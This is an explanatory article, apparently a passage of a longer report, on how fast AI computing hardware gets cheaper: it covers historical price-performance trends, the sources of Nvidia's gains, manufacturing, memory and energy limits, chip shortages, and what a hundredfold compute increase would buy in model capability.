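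Release prices can differ from what buyers pay. AI Impacts calculated that 32-bit computing took 12.5 years to become ten times cheaper based on release prices, but 17 years based on prices from online shops. Part of the gap came from the different starting dates of the two datasets. Shop prices also rose in 2017, probably because cryptocurrency miners were buying GPUs, and release prices would not show that rise.

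Datacentre chips often have no list price, since large customers negotiate their own deals. Del Sozzo and colleagues left about a third of their GPUs out of the per-dollar analysis because they couldn't find a price. Epoch AI estimated prices from reported transactions, executives' statements and the value of orders. For every chip except the H100 and H200, it used a single price for the whole period.

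Profit margins affect the comparison between companies. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e, a chip designed for AI, has about two and a half times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. But Google didn't sell the chip, so Epoch AI based its price on what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Nvidia's price includes its own relatively high profit margin. An outside buyer would probably pay more for the Google chip than Google does.

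A company that designs its own chips does pay less for them, so it can train models more cheaply. If more developers did the same, or if competition cut Nvidia's margins, average price-performance would rise without any improvement in the chips. But that would be a one-time gain, because margins can't stay below zero for long.

All these estimates of GPU progress use peak speeds. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Nvidia calculates its peaks at a clock speed that a chip can sustain only briefly before it gets too hot. This exaggerates how fast the chips are, but not necessarily how fast they are improving. If developers reach 40% of peak speed on both the old chip and the new one, the estimated growth rate is correct. If slow memory lowers that share from 40% to 30% over a decade, a 54-fold gain in peak speed becomes a 40-fold gain in actual speed.

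### The slow 2010s

Several studies of the 2010s found much slower progress. Grace (2017), writing for AI Impacts, reported that computing had become ten times cheaper about every four years over the previous couple of decades, but that the same drop now seemed to take about twelve. The underlying investigation, *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, found a doubling time of 3.7 years. Grace was cautious about the result because the sources conflicted and noise in the data could easily hide a few years of progress. Large errors in individual prices matter over five years, but they hardly affect the trend over many decades, which covers ten or fifteen orders of magnitude.

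In 2022, Epoch AI assembled a larger dataset of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Price-performance at 32 bits doubled every 2.46 years. It doubled every 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs that researchers commonly used for machine learning, and every 2.95 years for the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month. Epoch AI settled on an estimate of about two and a half years and thought anything below two was implausible, but its central estimate is now 1.7 years.

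The two results are compatible because the 2022 study covered GPUs of all kinds at a fixed 32 bits, while the 2026 estimate covers AI chips at the formats that suit them best. In the 2022 study, Epoch AI suspected that machine-learning GPUs appeared to improve faster partly because laboratories had started buying better ones, which would be a change in spending rather than in hardware. Buyers' rapid switch to Blackwell could inflate the 2026 figure in the same way. Comparing the P100 directly with the GB300 avoids this problem.

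Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, took Epoch AI's 470 GPUs and allowed the trend to change in 2015. They found that the doubling time lengthened from about 2.1 years to 3.7. (Their paper gives the rates as 14% and 8% a year, but these are base-ten logarithms. In ordinary terms, they are 39% and 21%.)

The slowdown was worse for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. Coyle and Hampton measured CPUs with tests that run real programs. From 2000 to 2005, the computing that a dollar bought doubled about every eighteen months. From 2015 to 2022, the average improvement across their four tests implies a doubling time of more than twenty years. One test lowers that average a lot, because computing became more expensive on it. On the two tests where doing many jobs at once raises a processor's score, the doubling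 time was about six or seven years.

The slowdown was real for general-purpose computing, but it is much less clear for AI. Tensor cores appeared two years after the break in Coyle and Hampton's 32-bit series, which misses most of the cores' early benefit. Coyle and Hampton used 32-bit speeds because Epoch AI had found similar trends in 16-bit and 32-bit performance. But Epoch AI had both 16-bit figures and prices for only 91 GPUs, and its confidence interval for their doubling time ran from 1.7 to 3.6 years, which is wide enough to hide a substantial difference between the two trends.

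### The longer record

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared several historical datasets and concluded that the number of instructions per second that a dollar buys had grown tenfold about every five years since the 1940s, or about a hundredfold every ten. For floating-point operations, which are more relevant to AI, its best estimate was tenfold every 7.7 years, or about twentyfold every ten.

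The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared machines from mechanical calculators to modern personal computers by the cost of performing a standard set of tasks. The cost of a computation fell by 37% a year between 1945 and 1980 and by 64% a year after 1980. These rates are changes in natural logarithms, so computation per dollar doubled every 1.9 years in the first period and every 1.1 years in the second, which is growth of about 40-fold and 600-fold per decade. A hundredfold per decade is therefore too low an estimate of price-performance growth in the 1980s and 1990s.

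The choice of test also matters here. For 1992 to 2002, Nordhaus compared the main series with WorldBench, a personal computer test published by the magazine *PC World*. Performance per dollar grew by 62% a year in the main series and 52% on WorldBench. Over ten years, those rates produce gains of about 490-fold and 180-fold.

The pace also varied greatly from decade to decade. By Nordhaus's estimates, price-performance grew about ninefold between 1975 and 1985, then about 1,700-fold between 1985 and 1995. A forecaster in 1985 who assumed that the next ten years would be like the last ten would have underestimated growth by a factor of nearly 200. In 2005 the same method would have overestimated it. Nordhaus's rate for the years after 1995 implies a gain of more than 400-fold per decade, but Coyle and Hampton found that the CPU computing power a dollar bought grew only about eightfold between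 2005 and 2015.

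## What could slow hardware progress over the next decade?

Since the pace has varied so much from decade to decade, forecasters can't safely assume that the recent rate of 49% a year will last until 2036. They can do better by asking what produced the recent gains and how much more improvement each source can provide.

### Where Nvidia's thousandfold gain came from

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has broken the company's progress down by cause. In a 2023 talk at Hot Chips, a conference for chip engineers, Dally explained a thousandfold rise in the speed at which a single Nvidia chip runs AI models. The slides, Hot Chips' *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), plot a rise from about 4 trillion operations a second in 2012 to 4,000 trillion with the H100. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended the series to the first Blackwell chip, the B200, at 20,000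 trillion. The causes multiply together:

| Source of the gain | 2012 chip to H100 | 2012 chip to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Specialised instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2 | 2 |
| More silicon per chip | – | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 4,800 |

People call this trend "Huang's law", after Jensen Huang, and NVIDIA credits *IEEE Spectrum* with the name. A 2020 *Wall Street Journal* column, quoted in The Chip Letter's *There’s a new law going on*, defined the law as AI chips more than doubling in performance every two years. A thousandfold gain per decade is a doubling every year, so people use the name about as loosely as "Moore's law". Huang's law is also the mixed-format estimate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found to be nearly double their own.

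Shorter formats help because the work of multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. In long multiplication, you multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other. Halving the bits therefore cuts the energy of a multiplication about fourfold, and two halvings, from 32 bits to 8, account for the factor of 16. In Dally's totals, the third halving, to 4 bits, contributed only a factor of two.

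Specialised instructions reduce overhead, which is the energy a processor uses to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch the numbers before it does any arithmetic. Dally (2026), in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an older manufacturing process, against 1.5 picojoules for a single multiply-and-add. An early tensor-core instruction performs 64 multiply-and-adds for 110 picojoules and incurs the overhead only once. Each multiply-and-add therefore uses about 2.2 picojoules in total instead of 31.5, a 14-fold reduction that is close to the 12.5 in the table.

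Many of a neural network's weights, the numbers that a developer adjusts in training, are close to zero. In a technique called sparsity, the developer sets two of every four weights to exactly zero and retrains the rest to compensate, and the chip skips the zeros.

Better manufacturing contributed surprisingly little. Dally found that it improved performance per watt only threefold as Nvidia went from a "28-nanometre" process to a "4-nanometre" one. The sevenfold difference between those names is misleading because they no longer refer to anything physical. The spacing between the wires, which Dally considers the relevant measure, shrank by slightly less than a factor of three.

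The B200's last doubling in speed came from putting two very large pieces of silicon, or dies, in one package, which Dally admits was cheating a little. The buyer pays for both dies, so this adds speed per chip but not much speed per dollar. Speed rose 5,000-fold but energy efficiency only 1,250-fold, so the newest chip must draw about four times as much power as the oldest.

### Which gains can be repeated

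Further gains from specialised instructions will be small. According to Dally, the overhead these instructions reduce is already down to about 11% on current GPUs, so eliminating it would make a chip only about 12% more efficient.

Number formats can still shrink a little. Nvidia has halved their width three times since 2012, and two more halvings would bring it down to a single bit. If each halving doubled the speed, the two together would give a fourfold gain. But even 4-bit arithmetic needs workarounds to stay accurate, because a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. Nvidia's engineers cut off the rare extreme values and spread the 16 over the range where most of the data lies, which makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6. They also give each group of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scaling factor, so each number occupies 4.5 bits. If 2-bit numbers needed the same factor, they would occupy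 2.5 bits each, and moving them would take 44% less energy than moving 4-bit numbers, rather than 50% less.

Dally thinks designers can still go well below 4 bits per number, and that clever coding could bring the average below one bit. Designers could also use logarithmic numbers, which store only an exponent. A chip multiplies two of them by adding the exponents, and in Dally's example the worst rounding error is 9%, against 13% for floating point. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that developers can keep gaining from narrower formats. They are surely right about the long run, but a further gain of two to four times over the next decade seems possible.

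Another doubling from sparsity would require skipping three of every four weights, which is useful only if the models stay accurate. Less regular patterns of zeros would allow more skipping, but Dally spent four or five years looking for an efficient way to support them in hardware before settling on the regular pattern.

In the 2024 slides, Dally forecast another tenfold gain in efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement combined, but gave no date. If that gain took ten years and better manufacturing added another threefold, efficiency would grow thirtyfold in a decade, or double about every two years. That would be far below the thousandfold gain of the previous decade. The estimate is rough at best, because the tenfold figure comes from a single line on a closing slide from a company that sells the chips.

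The computer scientist John Hennessy similarly judged, in slides from a January 2026 talk that Stanford published, that the first decade of specialised chips is nearly over and its easy gains "largely harvested". In 1975, Moore thought that cleverness was nearly exhausted as a source of growth. Growth did slow, as he predicted, but it continued at the slower rate for decades.

### Smaller transistors

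Fewer design gains could slow hardware progress unless transistors begin shrinking faster again, and recent data suggest a slowdown instead. In *What's next for computing?* (2026), Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computing, compared the average number of transistors on a CPU in each year from 1975 to 2025 with a line that doubles every two years. He concluded that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". His data, from a new processor database he compiled with colleagues at MIT, don't isolate manufacturing, because the number of transistors on a CPU also depends on how large a chip its maker chooses to sell.

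The roadmaps of chip manufacturers are more direct evidence. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of Nvidia's chips, began volume production of its 2-nanometre process, N2, in late 2025. N2P is an improved version of it. The next steps are these:

| Process | Production | Compared with | Speed at the same power | Or power at the same speed | Logic density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | About the start of 2027 | N2P | Up to 10% higher | Up to 20% lower | Not given |
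| N2U | 2028 | N2P | 3–4% higher | 8–10% lower | 1.02–1.03 times |
| A14 | 2028 | N2 | Up to 15% higher | Up to 30% lower | 1.23 times |

The N2U figures come from TSMC (2026) and the A14 figures from Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution*. The A16 figures come from 凤凰网's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), a Chinese report on TSMC's presentation in Munich in November. A16 is essentially N2P with the power supply moved to the back of the chip, which frees space for signal wires on the front. Nvidia is reportedly its first customer. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) noted in April that A16 had slipped to 2027.

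TSMC's move from N2 to A14 takes about three years and raises logic density 1.23-fold. At that pace, density would double in ten years, compared with about every two and a half years over the half-century to 2021. The outlook for energy efficiency looks better. A14 uses 30% less power than N2 for the same work, a 1.43-fold gain that would compound to about 3.3-fold per decade. That is slightly faster than the threefold gain Nvidia got from manufacturing in twelve years. TSMC also plans A12, a version of A14 with power delivered from the back of the chip, for 2029. 凤凰网 reports that A12 will be up to 2.3 times as energy efficient as N3P, a current TSMC process, but warns that such distant plans may change.

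It is unclear how close transistors are to a hard physical limit. If the barrier that holds a transistor off is too small, random heat can switch it on. Constantin cites a 2015 estimate that, because of this, the gate, the part that controls the current, can't be shorter than 4 to 5 nanometres in silicon. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, use published estimates of 0.5 to 3 nanometres for the smallest gate, and infer a minimum width of 2.5 to 15 nanometres for the whole transistor. In current chips the distance from one gate to the next is about 48 nanometres, and in the industry roadmap they cite, it falls only to 38 nanometres by 2037. So engineers expect cost and manufacturing difficulty to slow progress long before transistors reach their minimum physical size.

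Part of the difficulty is printing the circuit pattern on the silicon. Chipmakers do this with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and they can't print features much smaller than its wavelength without expensive workarounds. According to Constantin, the chair of the industry roadmap predicted that this method would reach its limits around 2029. "High-NA" EUV machines use wider optics to print finer lines, and TSMC plans to start using them in 2030 (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030*). TSMC's ability to wait until then suggests that printing isn't yet the main obstacle, or that the machines cost too much for what they add.

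Cost may be a tighter limit than size. The cost of a transistor stopped falling in 2011, and 凤凰网 reports that the price of a wafer, the disc of silicon from which chips are cut, could rise by up to 20% in 2027. If an A14 wafer costs 20% more than an N2 wafer and holds 1.23 times as many transistors, each transistor will be only about 2% cheaper. Price-performance has kept rising since 2011 because designers have got more computing out of each transistor. If they can no longer do that and transistors don't get cheaper, further gains will have to come from cheaper packaging and memory or from lower profit margins.

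### Memory

A processor keeps the data it is working on in SRAM, fast memory on the same piece of silicon. For years, SRAM cells have shrunk more slowly than other circuits, and they occupy a lot of space. In one of Google's early AI chips, memory took up 44% of the area, according to the Stanford slides. If a new process halved the area of everything else on such a chip but left the memory unchanged, the chip would shrink to 72% of its old size. A wafer would then hold about 1.4 times as many chips instead of twice as many.

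The outlook for SRAM has improved slightly. After a long gap in density gains, the 2-nanometre generation fits nearly 20% more SRAM into a square millimetre. A14 should hold 48 million bits per square millimetre, 1.28 times as many as N2P, according to 凤凰网. Design & Reuse's *TSMC plans A14 production for 2028* reports a target that could shrink the area of each cell by more than 19%, which would explain most of that gain. On these figures, SRAM would keep up with logic, but only because logic scaling has also slowed.

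Most of a large model's weights sit outside the processor, in DRAM. A DRAM cell stores a bit as electric charge in a capacitor, which must hold enough charge for the chip to detect. Manufacturers have maintained that charge by making the capacitors taller and thinner, but they can't do this indefinitely. DRAM density now only about doubles per decade.

AI chips use a stacked form of DRAM called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which transfers data much faster than ordinary DRAM but costs far more per gigabyte. Even so, its bandwidth has grown more slowly than processor speed. The Stanford slides show that between the second and seventh generations of Google's AI chips, peak 16-bit speed rose fiftyfold, from 46 trillion to 2,300 trillion operations a second, while memory bandwidth rose twelvefold. Constantin reports a 90,000-fold rise in processor speed over twenty years, compared with a thirtyfold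 rise in DRAM bandwidth.

The effect depends on what the model is doing. When a language model reads a prompt, it processes many tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, so the chip can use each weight many times after fetching it. When the model writes its answer, it produces one token at a time and has to read all of its weights for each one. Consider a model with 200 billion weights of 4 bits each, or 100 gigabytes in total:

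- A B200 reads 8 terabytes a second, so reading the weights once takes 12.5 milliseconds.
- Each token takes about 400 billion operations, which need 0.02 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed.

When the chip serves a single user, it generates at most 80 tokens a second and spends more than 99% of its time waiting for data. The operator can avoid most of this waiting by batching, which means serving hundreds of users together so that each weight fetched from memory is used for all of them. But the chip must still fetch a separate record of each user's conversation, and batching doesn't make the model faster for any one user.

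Memory bandwidth is particularly important for the claim that a human-level AI could soon think a hundred times faster, because extra arithmetic alone would mostly allow more copies of it to run. Dally says current systems reach about 250 tokens a second per user and that Nvidia aims for 2,500 to 5,000, or 10 to 20 times as many.

Slow memory has not stopped AI training from growing, though some people expected it to. In 2023 Constantin considered a scenario in which memory bandwidth limited the compute for the largest models to at most threefold growth by 2030. In that scenario GPT-5 would have arrived in 2040, but OpenAI released it in 2025. Slow memory limits training less than it limits writing answers, because the developer can process a lot of data with each set of weights, and programmers have found ways to fetch data less often. Constantin describes one, FlashAttention, which tripled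 the training speed of one small language model.

### Heat and the energy of computation

All the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so a limit on cooling or power is also a limit on computation. The lowest possible energy cost comes from a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is

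1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second on 700 watts, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is 240 million times the Landauer limit for one bit, but each operation involves many transistors. You can estimate from Ho and colleagues' figures for the H100 that about 5,000 transistors switch per operation. Each switch, including its share of the wiring, therefore uses about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, roughly 50,000 times the limit. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, similarly states that today's chips are less than six orders of magnitude above the minimum.

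Chipmakers can't use all of that room. A transistor that operated at the Landauer limit would make constant errors, and Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable storage takes ten to a hundred times more energy. They also include the wires, which consume energy every time a signal charges them up. Their formula for the energy of one operation is

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Here Q is the energy of one switch, N is the number of switches per operation (and the number of wires charged), C is the wire capacitance per metre, L is the average wire length and V is the voltage. The first term covers the transistors and the second covers the wires.

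Ho and colleagues assigned a range to each quantity. For transistors alone, the middle of the ranges is about 300 switches per 4-bit operation at 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules each, or 1.9 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule. Including wires, whose capacitance per metre has hardly changed in fifteen years, lowers the central estimate to 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule for the best possible chip of the current type. After converting between number formats, they put this at about 200 times the efficiency of an H100.

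The central estimate is that energy efficiency can still improve 200-fold, but one standard deviation is a factor of five, so the limit could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. At a fixed number format, the energy efficiency of GPUs has been doubling about every 2.7 years, and at that rate a 200-fold gain would take 21 years. If efficiency instead doubled every 1.7 years, to match recent price-performance, chips would reach the central estimate in 13 years, or around 2036. So this limit probably won't stop progress within a decade, but it could prevent a second hundredfold gain after the first.

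Long before then, electricity could become a large part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues calculate that running a $30,000 H100 for five years costs about $3,000 in electricity. Suppose that over a decade, hardware of the same speed becomes 54 times cheaper and energy efficiency improves 13-fold, as it would with a doubling time of 2.7 years. The hardware then costs about $560 and the electricity about $230, so computing becomes 42 times cheaper overall instead of 54. If efficiency didn't improve, computing would become only nine times cheaper.

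Designers can save energy by moving data less. Dally estimates that reading a number from a small block of SRAM nearby takes about 5 picojoules, reading it from the far side of the chip takes 50, and reading it from off the chip takes about ten times that. The energy rises because the signals travel farther. A program that keeps its data close to where the arithmetic is done can therefore use much less power with the same transistors.

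Reversible computing may also offer a way around the Landauer limit, which applies only when a computer erases information. An ordinary computer that adds 3 and 5 keeps the 8 and discards the inputs. A reversible computer would keep enough information to work backwards from the 8, copy out the answer and then undo the calculation, recovering most of the energy. Works in Progress' *computers of the future* describes how physicist Charles Bennett showed that this is possible in principle. Ho and colleagues leave reversible chips out of their estimate because these chips would require a very different design, and there is little reason to expect them to matter commercially by 2036.

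### Stacking, packaging and light

In 2021 there were good reasons to think chipmakers had plenty of room left to improve their chips. People had been announcing the end of Moore's law for decades, yet transistor density had stayed very close to its trend. The industry's roadmap implied a density of about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028, some twenty times that of Nvidia's chips at the time. After that, manufacturers could stack transistors in layers. A block of 100 layers at that density, 30 millimetres square and 4 millimetres thick, would hold roughly 100 trillion transistors. Flash memory manufacturers were already selling 144-layer chips, and AI programs should suit a stacked design unusually well because they are so regular. Several new kinds of memory also looked ready to replace DRAM.

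Four years later, only part of the argument had held up. One of the roadmap's main targets, an 8-nanometre half-pitch (half the distance from one wire to the next), had slipped from 2028 to 2033. The densest chips on sale had only about 35% more transistors per square millimetre than those of 2020. There was little news of most alternatives to DRAM, and stacks of many logic layers were still speculative. But DRAM had improved slightly faster than expected, and manufacturers had firmer plans for building its cells in three dimensions. Performance on AI work had also risen enormously, as optimists about AI hardware had expected, but this was mostly because designers devoted much more of each chip to matrix multiplication, and the density trend the optimists relied on contributed little.

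The physical argument for stacking still holds, but stacked logic is hard to cool because heat from the inner layers has to pass through the outer ones. The Stanford slides also list reliability, the share of working chips and the density of connections between layers as problems. Stacking has gone furthest in memory, which uses less power than logic, but Constantin warned in 2023 that heat might make more than twelve layers infeasible even there. Stacking shortens the wires, which saves energy and time, but manufacturers still have to pay for the transistors in every layer, so it makes computing cheaper only if they can add layers for less than the cost of separate chips.

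Advanced packaging, which is already in use, joins several dies so closely that they work as one chip. This lets designers build chips larger than the area a lithography machine can print at once. The B200, for example, joins two dies that are each as large as that limit allows. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that packaging can also save money, because a fault ruins less silicon when the dies are small.

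Light may be more useful for moving data than for computing. Optical switches can be extremely fast, but Constantin notes that the channels guiding the light can't be much narrower than its wavelength of hundreds of nanometres, so they take up far more space than transistors. Size matters less for links between chips. High-speed electrical signals fade within a short distance, which is why Nvidia packs 72 GPUs tightly into a single cabinet. Google already used optical switching to connect thousands of its fourth-generation AI chips. Such links make it easier to use many chips together, but they don't make each chip cheaper.

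Replacing silicon would take longer. Researchers have built simple processors from semiconductors only a few atoms thick. The first, in 2017, had 115 transistors. According to *Chips in the Flatland* (2026), the latest have about as many transistors as the Intel 4004 from 1971, and run at about a hundredth of the frequency of comparable silicon chips. A technology at this stage is unlikely to affect the price of AI computing within ten years.

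### Shortages and power

Developers can pay more for computing even as the technology improves, because demand can grow faster than production. Demand has grown. *Media Monitor* reports that six of the largest cloud companies are on track to spend more than $700 billion on computing infrastructure in 2026, about twice their 2025 record.

Several industries have to expand together to meet demand for AI chips. Each chip needs a wafer from a leading-edge factory, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, and a shortage of any one of them delays the finished chip. Memory is currently scarce. HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for much of the same factory capacity, so the AI boom also affects buyers of phones and computers. New factories take years to build, and a manufacturer that expands too much can be left with expensive idle equipment after the boom. Even so, TSMC is adding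 several factories for its 2-nanometre process and more capacity for packaging and stacking, an expansion that *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (Shilov, 2026) calls unprecedented in scale.

It is hard to say how much scarcity has raised the price of AI compute. The purchase price of an H100 fell between 2023 and 2025 despite heavy demand. But Epoch AI's price series ends in 2025, so it doesn't cover this year's memory shortage, and the forecast rise in wafer prices is for 2027. Wafers are only part of the cost of a chip, so a 20% increase in their price need not make finished chips 20% more expensive. Nvidia's margins are high enough to absorb some of the increase, but it has little reason to do so while demand is this strong.

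Even a large price rise has a limited effect if it is a single event. Suppose that price-performance doubles every d years and that a shortage multiplies prices by p. Buyers then have to wait

d × log₂ p

years for better chips to make up the difference. With a doubling time of 1.7 years, a 20% rise sets buyers back by about five months. If memory made up 30% of a chip's cost and its price doubled, the chip would cost 30% more and the delay would be about eight months. Doubling the price of the whole chip would cost buyers 1.7 years. When the shortage ends and prices return to normal, the delay disappears.

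A slower trend would reduce progress much more than a shortage, because the loss compounds. If growth in price-performance fell from 49% to 30% a year, the gain over ten years would be 14-fold instead of 54-fold, and a hundredfold gain would take seventeen and a half years instead of eleven and a half. A forecaster can tell the two apart by looking at the chips as well as their prices. Higher prices for chips that are improving as usual suggest a shortage. The small steps in TSMC's roadmap are evidence of a slower trend in manufacturing, since they would remain small even if memory were plentiful.

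Electricity could limit total computing even if chips keep getting cheaper, because a company may be able to afford more chips than it can power. The large cloud companies are adding computing capacity faster than the grid can supply power, according to *Media Monitor*. A new data centre also needs a site, a grid connection and usually planning permission, and local opposition can delay all of these. If a company's power supply is fixed, its total computing can grow only as fast as energy efficiency improves, which would be about 13-fold in ten years at a constant number format.

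## What would a hundred times more compute buy?

If the same money eventually buys a hundred times more compute, whether that takes ten years or fifteen, an AI developer could train a larger model, run a hundred times as many copies of an existing one, or let each copy work much longer on a problem. None of these would make a single system run a hundred times faster.

### Why one system speeds up less

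Since the mid-2000s, chips have improved mainly by doing more calculations in parallel. A chain of reasoning can't take full advantage of that, because a language model writes one token at a time and has to read its weights from memory for each one. The memory bandwidth of Nvidia's datacentre GPUs grows only about eightfold per decade.

An operator can spread the model over many chips, so that each reads only part of the weights. But a model runs its calculations in a sequence of layers, and the chips then have to exchange results at every layer. A B200 needs 12.5 milliseconds to read a model with 100 gigabytes of weights, and a hundred B200s could read it in 0.125 milliseconds. If the model has 100 layers and each exchange takes 10 microseconds, the exchanges add a millisecond per token. The hundred chips would then produce a single answer only 11 times as fast as one chip, and even ten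 thousand chips would be less than 13 times as fast.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), counts faster thinking as a major advantage of AI over brains, even with diminishing returns. That is reasonable, since a researcher who thought 11 times faster than everyone else would be formidable.

### Training a larger model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers measure its errors with a number called the loss. They calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If the model reads "I really like" and gives "chocolate" a probability of 10%, its loss on that token is 2.3. At 20%, the loss is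 1.6.

Loss falls fairly predictably as compute grows, and the formulas that describe this are called scaling laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that, for well-chosen model sizes, loss was proportional to

C^(−0.05)

where C is training compute. With a hundred times more compute, the loss is multiplied by 100^(−0.05) ≈ 0.79, so it falls by 21%.

This law can't hold forever, because it would eventually take the loss to zero, and no model can predict text perfectly. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a law with a floor:

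L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and training takes about 6 × N × D operations. The floor is 1.69, and the other two terms are the loss that a developer can reduce. The team found that developers should increase N and D in about equal proportion, so a hundredfold gain in compute pays for ten times the weights and ten times the text. Starting from DeepMind's own model Chinchilla, the law gives these results:

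| | Weights | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.247 | 1.94 |
| 100 times the compute | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.124 | 1.81 |
| 100 times the compute, same text | 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.181 | 1.87 |

A hundredfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss but lowers total loss by only 6%. If the developer has no more text to train on, the reducible loss falls by just 27%. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade, though they think advanced models might generate good training data, for example in simulations.

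The larger model also costs about ten times as much to run per token. If hardware becomes a hundred times cheaper, a developer can therefore run only ten times as many copies of the new model for the same money, and has to trade model size against the number of copies.

### Why a small fall in loss can matter

Loss is an average over easy and hard tokens, so a 6% fall can hide a large change on the hard ones. Suppose one token in a hundred depends on reasoning, such as the result of a calculation, and a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 90%. The loss on that token falls by 4.5, but the average falls by only 0.045, little more than a third of the improvement in the Chinchilla example.

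Small gains in reliability also compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes a hundred-step task without error 13% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time.

A few more orders of magnitude of compute can make a model much more capable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, estimates that GPT-4 took 100,000 to a million times as much effective compute to train as GPT-2. The best language models were barely coherent in 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, but they answered questions fluently by early 2023. A hundredfold gain is two of those five or six orders of magnitude.

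OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, thinks loss is the right thing to watch. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argued that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and published OpenAI's own record of loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss on a sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, the probability a model typically gives to the correct next token rises by 17% a year. But OpenAI plotted loss against dates, and Raschka would have liked to see it plotted against training compute. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell how much of the recent fall came from extra compute and how much from better methods.

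### The Capabilities Index

To find out what compute buys in practice, you need a measure of what models can do. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes as a combination of nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index borrows a technique from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. The statistical model, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), gives each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and predicts the score as

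1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The zero point is arbitrary, like zero degrees Celsius, so only differences between scores are meaningful, and it makes no sense to say that one model is a hundred times as capable as another.

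The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps at length before answering, in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. The training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year. At these rates, compute would grow a hundredfold in 2.9 years, and the best score would rise by about 40 points in that time. But this overstates the effect of compute alone, because developers also improved their algorithms and data.

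It would be better to compare models that differ only in compute. For the leading closed models, little compute data is available. Meta's open Llama models are more useful, because Meta trained the models within each of these two families on about the same amount of text, so their compute is roughly proportional to their size:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Ratio of compute | Gain in points |
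|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | 7 billion weights, 98.4 | 70 billion weights, 113.6 | 10 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 8 billion weights, 115.4 | 405 billion weights, 129.0 | 50 | 13.6 |

If the score rises by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in compute, these gains imply that a hundredfold increase would add 16 to 30 points. Adding 16 points to the original GPT-4's score would bring it to about the level of OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and adding 30 would bring it to about the level of GPT-5.3 Codex, from February 2026. At the recent pace of progress, a gain of 16 to 30 points takes one to two years.

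This estimate is rough, since the confidence intervals for the smaller models span 15 points or more. It could also be too high for large models, because going from 70 billion to 405 billion weights in the Llama 3.1 family used nearly six times the compute and added only 3.5 points.

The index has also risen when loss has hardly changed. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. GPT-5.2 scores 27 points higher than GPT-4 on the index. The comparison could be misleading, since OpenAI measured loss on a small sample and the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact.

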